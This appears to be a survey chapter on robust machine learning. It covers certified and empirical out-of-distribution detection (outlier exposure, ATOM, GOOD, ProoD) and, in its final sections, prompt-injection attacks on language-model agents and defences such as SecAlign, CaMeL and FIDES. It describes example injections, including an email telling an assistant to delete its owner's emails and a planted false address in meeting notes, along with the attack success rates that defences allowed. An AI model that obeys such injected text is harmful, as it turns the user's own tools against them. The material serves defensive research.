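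*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) measures both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-served group of people or records. The figures are averages over five data sets. XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees. The three DRO methods define their ambiguity sets by giving different weights to the training examples, and none used information about which group an example belonged to.

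| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| DRO, CVaR | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| DRO, χ² | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| DRO, KL | 69.0% | 43.2% |

All three DRO methods had average accuracy two to three points lower than the ordinary network. The best of them raised worst-group accuracy by three points, but the KL version did worse than the ordinary network on both measures. XGBoost, which is not designed for distributional robustness, had higher worst-group accuracy than two of the three DRO methods.

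*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) also notes that DRO has been ineffective on real tabular shifts, and points to a difference from image data. Fog changes a picture of a cat but not its label. In tables, the same features may go with a different outcome in another place or year, often because an unrecorded variable has changed. Neither multiplicative noise on the features nor a shift that keeps every label fixed includes that case.

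## Confidence on inputs that belong to no known class

In all the shifts considered so far, the correct answer was one of the model's classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct answer for a photograph of a chimpanzee, because none of its ten classes includes apes. It should report low confidence, so that a person can check the picture or the system can switch to a safe mode. Confidence here means the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class. With ten classes, it cannot fall below 10%, its value when all the classes are equally likely.

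An attacker may want a classifier that has no chimpanzee class to confidently label a picture of a chimpanzee "dog". Guaranteeing that this can't happen is in one way easier than guaranteeing correct classification, because the proof has to cover only pictures that belong to no known class.

### Outlier exposure

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ordinary ReLU networks are inherently overconfident. As one multiplies an input by ever larger factors, the ReLU units eventually stop changing state and the network becomes linear. The differences between the class scores then grow without limit, and for almost every input the confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but networks are often confident about unfamiliar pictures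 too.

The standard remedy is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They add a large, varied collection of unrelated pictures to the training data and penalise the network for being confident about them:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(z)\Big]$$

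Here x is an image from a known class, with label y, z is an outlier, and K is the number of classes. The second term is smallest when the model gives every class probability 1/K. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web.

Researchers usually measure detection by the AUC, the chance that a random familiar picture gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A useless detector scores 50%. Outlier exposure raised the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 97.8%, tested on kinds of pictures that were not among the training outliers. A classifier of house numbers learned to detect emojis, although its training outliers were natural photographs. Variety in the outliers seems to matter, since a network trained on outliers made by distorting images with noise memorised the noise pattern and detected other outliers no better than before.

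### ACET and ATOM under stronger attacks

Outlier exposure offers almost no protection against an attacker. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, with the cut-off set so that it accepted 95% of familiar pictures. It accepted 3.66% of unfamiliar pictures before an attack and 99.94% after one.

Two defences, ACET and ATOM, add adversarial training. ACET, from Hein and colleagues, searches around each outlier for the small change that raises confidence most, then trains the network to give low confidence to the changed input. The original version used noise images as outliers, and later versions used photographs. ATOM gives the classifier an extra class for unfamiliar pictures and trains mainly on outliers that are hard to recognise as unfamiliar. In each round on CIFAR-10, it uses the current network to rank 400,000 outliers by familiarity,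 skips the 50,000 most familiar and trains on the next 100,000. It attacks the outliers in half of each training batch.

Chen and colleagues reported an AUC under attack of 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on CIFAR-100 for ATOM, compared with 78.1% and 59.5% for ACET.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested the published ATOM and ACET networks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. The networks had been trained to withstand an l-infinity radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, but the new attack used only 0.01. ATOM's AUC fell to between 9% and 40% on four sets of unfamiliar pictures for CIFAR-10, and to 15% or less for CIFAR-100. ACET's AUC fell to 2.1% or less for CIFAR-100 but stayed between 80.5% and 98.3% for CIFAR-10.

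The earlier attacks probably failed because these networks are often flat around outliers, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Meinke and colleagues therefore started PGD from several points, including a lower-contrast version of the image and copies with a little noise added. They also used Square Attack and aimed every attack at the final detection score.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, by Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), found another common mistake. Some designers had tested their detectors with attacks aimed at the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detectors directly, altering both familiar and unfamiliar pictures by up to 8/255, almost all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing.

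### GOOD: certifying the whole classifier

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, replaced the attack on outliers with a proof. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bounds to compute a ceiling on the classifier's confidence for every change within the radius, and trains the network to lower that ceiling. This gives a guaranteed AUC, a floor that corresponds to certified accuracy:

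**guaranteed AUC ≤ true worst-case AUC ≤ attacked AUC ≤ ordinary AUC**

In the worst case, the attacker raises the classifier's confidence on every unfamiliar picture as far as the threat model allows and leaves the familiar ones unchanged.

GOOD worked best when the known classes were house numbers. At a radius of 0.03, GOOD100 had a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 pictures, while attacks reduced outlier exposure's AUC to 62.5%. GOOD100's classification accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% of an ordinarily trained network. For comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 85.2% for a network trained with interval bounds to classify house numbers robustly at the smaller radius of 0.01. ACET's AUC under attack was 99.5%, still higher than GOOD100's guaranteed AUC.

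CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the outlier collection contained some pictures of cats, dogs and other CIFAR-10 classes. A network can't have low confidence on these without also losing confidence on real CIFAR-10 pictures. GOOD80 therefore enforces the guarantee only on the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to bound. Against CIFAR-100 pictures, this raised the ordinary AUC from 70.0% to 85.6% and lowered the guaranteed AUC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

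The method also has to bound the difference between every ordered pair of class scores. Counting each class paired with itself, there are 100 pairs for ten classes and 10,000 for a hundred. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its classification accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD: certifying a small detector

ProoD, the system that Meinke and colleagues designed, splits the task between two networks. A small detector gives a probability d(x) that picture x is familiar. An unrestricted classifier gives the probability c_k(x) of each class k, assuming that the picture is familiar. An unfamiliar picture should tell us nothing about the class, so each class gets 1/K in that case. The combined probability is

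$$p_k(x)=d(x)\,c_k(x)+\big(1-d(x)\big)\frac1K$$

However badly an attacker fools the classifier, c_k(x) cannot exceed 1. Putting in 1 gives

$$p_k(x)\;\le\;d(x)+\frac{1-d(x)}{K}=\frac{K-1}{K}\,d(x)+\frac1K$$

The right-hand side grows with d(x). If d̄(x) is a proven ceiling on the detector's output over the whole threat model, then

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p_k(x')\;\le\;\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar d(x)+\frac1K$$

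For ten classes, the limit is 0.9 × d̄(x) + 0.1. If no allowed change to the chimpanzee picture can raise the detector's output above 0.2, the final confidence cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28%, even if the attacker makes the classifier assign 100% probability to "dog". An upper bound of 0.05 on the detector's output lowers the limit to 14.5%, while a bound of 1 gives no protection.

The bound already allows for the classifier's worst possible output, so it requires no proof about the classifier, which can be any network, including one far too large for interval bounds. The detector has a single output and only five layers with weights. It takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for the GOOD network.

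Training the detector is also simpler. With g as its raw score and d = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ln(1+e^{-g(x)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ln(1+e^{\bar g(z)})\big]$$

where ḡ(z) is the interval bound on the highest score an attacker could reach near outlier z. Familiar pictures enter without any bound, which is why the guarantee covers only unfamiliar ones.

Meinke and colleagues then freeze the detector and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output. Because the detector no longer changes, training the classifier cannot weaken the guarantee. They also tried adding a detector to an already trained classifier. This never changes the predicted class, since the formula keeps the classes in the same order. The guarantees were usually weaker, but the method is useful when retraining the classifier is undesirable.

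On unaltered outliers, both networks help keep confidence low. The classifier has learned to assign them low confidence, so the final confidence is low even when the detector is wrong. If an attack fools the classifier, the detector still limits how high the final confidence can rise.

The detector is cautious because it is trained as if familiar and unfamiliar pictures were equally common. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant Δ to its score. For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds that a picture is familiar by e³, or about 20. This raises a ceiling of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) to 0.83 (odds of about 5 to 1), and the confidence limit becomes 85%. A larger Δ improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. They set Δ by hand because training would increase it until the guarantee disappeared.

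### Negative weights and distant inputs

ProoD also prevents the rising confidence that Hein and colleagues found in ordinary networks. The detector's last hidden layer consists of ReLU units, so its outputs h_j are never negative. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights on these outputs to be negative by writing each one as minus an exponential. The score is then

$$g(x)=b-\sum_j a_j\,h_j(x),\qquad a_j>0$$

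The detector's score can never exceed b. As an input moves far away in a fixed direction, the network eventually becomes linear, and each h_j either grows or stays constant, because it cannot keep falling without becoming negative. If at least one h_j grows, the score falls without limit, the detector's output approaches 0 and the final confidence approaches 1/K.

For example, let b = 3 and let one unit with weight −0.5 grow by 1 at each step. The score is 0 after 6 steps, which gives a detector output of 50%. After 20 steps the score is −7 and the output is below 0.1%.

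The theorem requires at least one unit to grow. Meinke and colleagues searched for 100 directions in which the detector would remain confident, and its output fell towards zero in all of them. Because pixel values are bounded, this property matters more for other kinds of data than for images.

### What the guarantee is worth

Meinke and colleagues trained every method in the table except outlier exposure, which has no radius, for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01. The AUCs are averages of their results on four sets of unfamiliar pictures: CIFAR-100, house numbers, classrooms and smooth noise.

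| Method | Classification accuracy | Ordinary AUC | Attacked AUC, 0.01 | Guaranteed AUC, 0.01 | Attacked AUC, 8/255 | Guaranteed AUC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.1% | 1.3% | none | about 0% | none |
| ACET | 93.4% | 93.6% | 13.1% | none | 1.7% | none |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 88.0% | 34.8% | none | 3.2% | none |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 90.3% | 79.4% | 58.5% | 76.0% | 48.7% |
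| GOOD100 | 87.0% | 75.6% | 59.9% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 97.0% | 49.9% | 49.0% | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| ProoD's detector alone | no classes | 68.2% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 47.0% |

ProoD classifies as accurately as outlier exposure and detects unaltered outliers about as well. On the three sets other than smooth noise, its guaranteed AUC is higher than the attacked AUC of both ATOM and ACET, and it passes the strict test against both networks. The interval bounds are tight, with at most 1.4 points between ProoD's guaranteed and attacked AUC on any set.

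At a radius of 8/255, three times the one used in training, ProoD and GOOD kept most of their guarantees, while ATOM and ACET lost nearly all their remaining robustness.

ProoD's guarantee is still weak in absolute terms. A detector that scored pictures at random would have an AUC of 50%, and no attack could lower it. ProoD's guaranteed 49% is an achievement only because ProoD also reaches 97% on unaltered pictures. Methods that score close to zero under attack do worse than random because the attack makes them rate unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than pictures from known classes.

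A user also has to choose a cut-off. At the cut-off where ProoD accepts 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, it accepts at most 48% of the unaltered pictures in each unfamiliar set. After an attack at 0.01, it accepts at least 98.7% of the pictures in each of those sets. The AUC does not show this because it averages over all cut-offs, including ones that would reject most familiar pictures. GOOD80 accepts between 25% and 85% under attack at the same cut-off, but neither method has a useful guarantee there.

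Results vary with the set of known classes. With nine animal groups from ImageNet as the known classes, ProoD had 97.25% classification accuracy and guaranteed AUCs of 57.5% against flowers, 67.4% against aircraft and 65.7% against cars. Attacks reduced outlier exposure's AUC to below 2% on all three. For CIFAR-100, ProoD's guaranteed AUC averaged 17%, while ATOM's AUC under attack was 68%, though ATOM's classification accuracy was nine points lower. At the larger radius of 8/255, ATOM's AUC under attack fell to 18% and ProoD's guaranteed AUC to 14%.

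An ordinary adversarially trained classifier is a stronger baseline than ATOM or ACET. Meinke and colleagues took one from RobustBench with 87.35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as GOOD80's. Its attacked AUC averaged 82% at 0.01, slightly above GOOD80's 79.4%. Adding ProoD's detector barely changed this and provided a guaranteed AUC of about 15%. Where a loss of seven or eight points of accuracy is acceptable, the empirical defence therefore detects attacked outliers at least as well as GOOD80, but without GOOD's guaranteed minimum AUC. ProoD's advantage is that it loses no accuracy.

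### The choice of outliers

The bound is proven for each picture, but it isn't guaranteed to be low for a new kind of picture. How low it is depends on what the detector learned from its training outliers. When Meinke and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 system with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, ProoD's ordinary AUC against CIFAR-100 was 96.0%. With outliers from OpenImages, it was 89.8%. They recommend OpenImages for future work because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it over offensive labels.

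Some unfamiliar inputs are close to familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues' digit classifier separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0% without having trained on letters, but its guaranteed AUC at a radius of 0.3 was only 3.3%. Some letters, such as l, look the same as digits even to people, and changes as large as that radius can make other letters look more like digits.

### Attacks on familiar pictures and later detectors

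ProoD does not protect images from known classes. An attacker can make the system confidently classify a dog as a cat, or lower its confidence so that it rejects a genuine dog. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) measured the misclassification in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Under AutoAttack, ProoD's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.46% to 2.69% at a perturbation size of 2/255, and to zero at 8/255.

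Franco and colleagues' own system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's detector but adds noise to the picture and cleans it with a diffusion model before classifying it. Accuracy under attack rose to 73.34% at 2/255 and 27.14% at 8/255. On unfamiliar pictures, AUC under attack at 0.01 rose from 64.2% to 83.2%, while the guaranteed AUC stayed at 59.5%. The improvement is entirely empirical, and they acknowledge that the randomness of diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective.

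They also report a guaranteed AUC of 89.0% for l2 changes, based on randomised smoothing, but this figure is not a valid lower bound. Their theorem applies only when the smoothed confidence is above 50%, and they give every other picture a score of zero. Zero is the best possible score for an unfamiliar picture, so one without a certificate counts as safely detected. When the smoothed confidence is above about 66%, the theorem's limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

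Azizmalayeri and colleagues used adversarial training to defend their detector, ATD, against attacks on both familiar inputs and outliers. ATD works on features from an already robust network and trains on attacked familiar pictures, attacked outliers and artificial features from a generator trained to fool it. It did much better than earlier methods at 8/255, but it has no certificate. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) report a further gain with *HALO*, another empirical defence, whose attacked AUC was on average 7.1 points higher than that of the next best method.

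Detectors designed for already trained networks remain easy to attack. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that an attack of size 8/255 on unfamiliar pictures reduced the AUC of plain confidence on CIFAR-10 to 3.8%. Their method, ROSS, computes a detection score on 25 noisy copies, takes the median and rewards scores that vary little. Its best version reached 58.8%. However, the attack followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS itself. An attack on the whole procedure, averaged over the noise, might reduce the AUC further.

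Some newer certificates cover a different risk. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive. Its method, WARDEN, limits false alarms on familiar inputs and errors in what the detector adds to its memory, wherever an attacker places the outliers. In a test, the attacker moved each outlier towards its nearest familiar example in feature space. The certificates held at every attack strength, but the share of outliers that WARDEN detected fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when they were moved halfway, and to 0.4% when they were moved three quarters of the way.

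## Language-model agents with enforced separation of data and commands

An image classifier only returns a label, but an agent built on a large language model can send messages, make payments or delete files by using programs called tools. It also reads emails, web pages and files. In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction into text that the agent will read, and the agent obeys it as if its user had written it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant named Marvin to delete all its owner's emails.

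The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of text. Databases had a similar weakness when programs sent them commands and customers' data in a single string, and programmers solved it by sending the two separately. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that separating commands from data is harder for language models because natural language has no grammar that distinguishes them, and because training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

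### Why small certified radii do not fit text

A certificate for an image covers every change up to a fixed size, but an attacker who writes an email has no such limit. The threat model in *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker add an "arbitrarily long instruction" to the data.

A larger certified radius would not help either, because the agent's answer should depend on the text. If the meeting time in an email changes, the agent's summary should change too. The defence only needs to stop the email's writer from controlling the agent's actions.

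Patch attacks are a closer parallel, since a patch can contain anything but covers only one region. For an agent, that region is all the text that did not come from the user, so the defender even knows where it is. Deleting that text would be safe, but then the agent could not answer an email or look anything up.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a request and some data as separate inputs. A small program marks the boundary with reserved separators and removes any copies of them from the data. The designers then fine-tune the model to answer only the request, using some examples that have an extra instruction in the data. For such an input x with correct response y₊, the loss is −ln p(y₊ | x).

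SecAlign also shows the model the wrong response, y₋, which obeys the injected instruction. For a classifier with ten classes, making the right label more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model has countless possible responses, so raising the probability of one may hardly affect another. SecAlign therefore trains on the contrast between them:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p(y_+\mid x)}{p_0(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{p(y_-\mid x)}{p_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

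Here p₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.22 when the right response becomes twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely.

SecAlign resembles adversarial training, but it takes its injected instructions at random from other examples instead of searching for the most harmful ones. In that respect it is closer to data augmentation.

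In the designers' own tests, StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%, and SecAlign to 0%. Narisetty and colleagues summarise later evaluations in which stronger attackers broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, much as later attacks had broken many image defences.

SecAlign also made agents much less useful. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of the tasks without a defence and 6.2% with SecAlign. SecAlign's training examples had always put the injected instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's own request.

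Meta-SecAlign moves about half of the injected instructions to the beginning of the data and uses the model's own earlier responses as training targets. The same Llama model then completed 84.5% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases. Only Llama 3.3 completed more tasks than its undefended version, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call. Three other models lost between 1.0 and 2.1 points.

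A success rate of 1.9% can still be too high if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.981¹⁰⁰, or about 85%. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) objects to trained defences for this reason and considers 99% a failing grade in security.

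### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Willison's 2023 proposal used two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text so that the privileged model never receives it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds an interpreter that runs the privileged model's plan and checks each step.

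Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's title and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. From this request alone, the privileged model writes a program such as:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = read("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = read("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
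send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Each `read` step calls the quarantined model and stores its answer in a variable. The interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. Other people can edit the notes, so `notes` is untrusted, as are `title` and `address`, which derive from it.

Before each tool runs, the interpreter consults a policy. Suppose the policy lets an email go out if its address comes from a trusted source or if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user. An attacker who can edit the notes might try three things:

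- **An instruction to delete files.** Nothing happens, because the program contains no deletion step and the quarantined model has no tools.
- **A false address.** The quarantined model returns the attacker's address. With two models and no interpreter, the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL stops and asks the user, because the address came from the notes and the attacker has no permission to read the document.
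- **A false title.** Suppose it names another document that Bob may read. The email satisfies the policy, and Bob receives the wrong document.

CaMeL would also ask the user for approval when the notes were genuine but Bob did not yet have permission to read the document. Willison worries that people who get many such requests will start to approve everything.

### What CaMeL guarantees

If u is the user's request and π(u) is the program written from it, then for every possible untrusted text d,

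$$\text{steps run}(u,d)\;\subseteq\;\text{steps written in }\pi(u)$$

and every tool call that runs has passed the policy. The text can be of any length. This is an architectural guarantee, since it holds whatever the quarantined model has learned and even if an attacker dictates all its answers. ProoD's proof likewise allowed for the worst output of its large classifier and relied on a small detector.

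The guarantee does not ensure that the values are correct, as the example of the false title illustrates. It also doesn't protect text that the agent only reports to the user, so a deceptive web page can still produce a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly left this problem out of scope. The designers also showed that private information can leak through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing.

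Protection also depends on correct labels and policies. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted. If no policy covers a tool that shares files, the interpreter will not block it. The interpreter must be free of errors too, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing its Python-like language with one designed for security, in which the labels are part of the type system.

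Some rules concern a whole plan and not a single step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check that examines the program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, then tests rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{isolate computer}\Rightarrow\text{approval already requested})$$

where AG means "in every state on every path". The rule stops an agent from disconnecting a computer from the network before it has requested approval. If a rule fails, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model can repair the plan. To keep the diagram finite, the checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times. It can therefore reject safe plans, as an incomplete verifier does when its bounds are too loose. It covers 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools. The others depend on facts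 that are known only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a file.

### The loss of usefulness

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Meta-SecAlign adds no computation after training.

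The result depends on the planning model. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 harmless tasks, and in another 22 both produced plans that failed to do what the user wanted. The tests included no undefended run, so these figures don't show how much of the shortfall CaMeL caused.

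AgentDojo also suits CaMeL, because only six of its tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison.

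In the table, CaMeL's completion rates on AgentDojo are from runs under attack, and the others are from runs without attacks. The DRIFT design also starts from a plan but can approve some changes to it.

| Benchmark | Defence and model | Completed without defence | Completed with defence | Successful attacks with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 6.2% | 0% |
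| | Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| | Meta-SecAlign, Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 87.6% | 2.2% |
| | CaMeL, o3 | 84% | 77% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| | CaMeL, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | DRIFT, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 30.0% | 0.8% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL loses a few more points than the better of the trained defences, which may be acceptable in exchange for a guarantee. On AgentDyn, its 0% attack success rate has no value, since an agent that never finishes a task could achieve the same. CaMeL fails there because it fixes the program before reading anything, so it cannot add a step that a web page shows to be necessary.

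Meta-SecAlign is clearly the more useful defence on AgentDyn, but the evidence for its security is weaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, so a determined attacker might succeed more than 9% of the time. The rise from 10% to 55% also comes from the unusual Llama 3.3 model, so it does not show that such training generally makes agents better at open-ended tasks.

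### Planning for what the screen might show

One remedy is to write a program with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this for agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it plans for what might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a login page. At each branch, quarantined models describe the screen and check whether it matches the plan. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's AgentDojo programs.

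The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models while using 1.88 times as many tokens. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. The defended system completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, and 28% on the first attempt. A user who cannot tell which attempt worked would see a success rate closer to 28%.

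Branches also give false content more influence. A misleading screen can make a quarantined model report something untrue, and the program then follows the wrong branch, for example to another website, although it still cannot take a step outside the program. Foerster and colleagues tested extra checks based on the page's code and on a second model, but neither reliably prevented the program from following the wrong branch. Policies are also hard to write for such agents because a click, unlike a tool that sends email, has no clear purpose of its own. It might log in or delete a file, depending on the screen.

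### Designs that plan one step at a time

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) developed FIDES at Microsoft. It also labels data and enforces policies, but its planner chooses each action after the previous one has finished, so the agent can react to events. In the tests by Foerster and colleagues, a version of FIDES adapted for screens performed about as well as the CaMeL version but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, because it called the planner at every step.

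Labels combine by simple rules. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that reads an email shared by Alex and Priya and another shared by Alex and Marco:

$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex, Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

The agent can send Alex an answer based on both emails, but it needs approval to send that answer to Marco. This prevents an accidental leak even when there is no attacker.

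It is less certain how well all such designs withstand attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security tools for agents, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. On part of AgentDojo with a small model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. They tried only one tailored attack, written by hand, and acknowledge that the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

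Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. An experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, applies similar policies to selected tools. In Agent Framework's default mode, the main model receives a reference in place of untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text. If developers let the main model read the text directly, the agent can follow a helpful instruction on a web page, but the rest of the run counts as untrusted, and a person must approve any call to a tool that doesn't accept untrusted input. Developers have to label each source of data themselves, and the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public.
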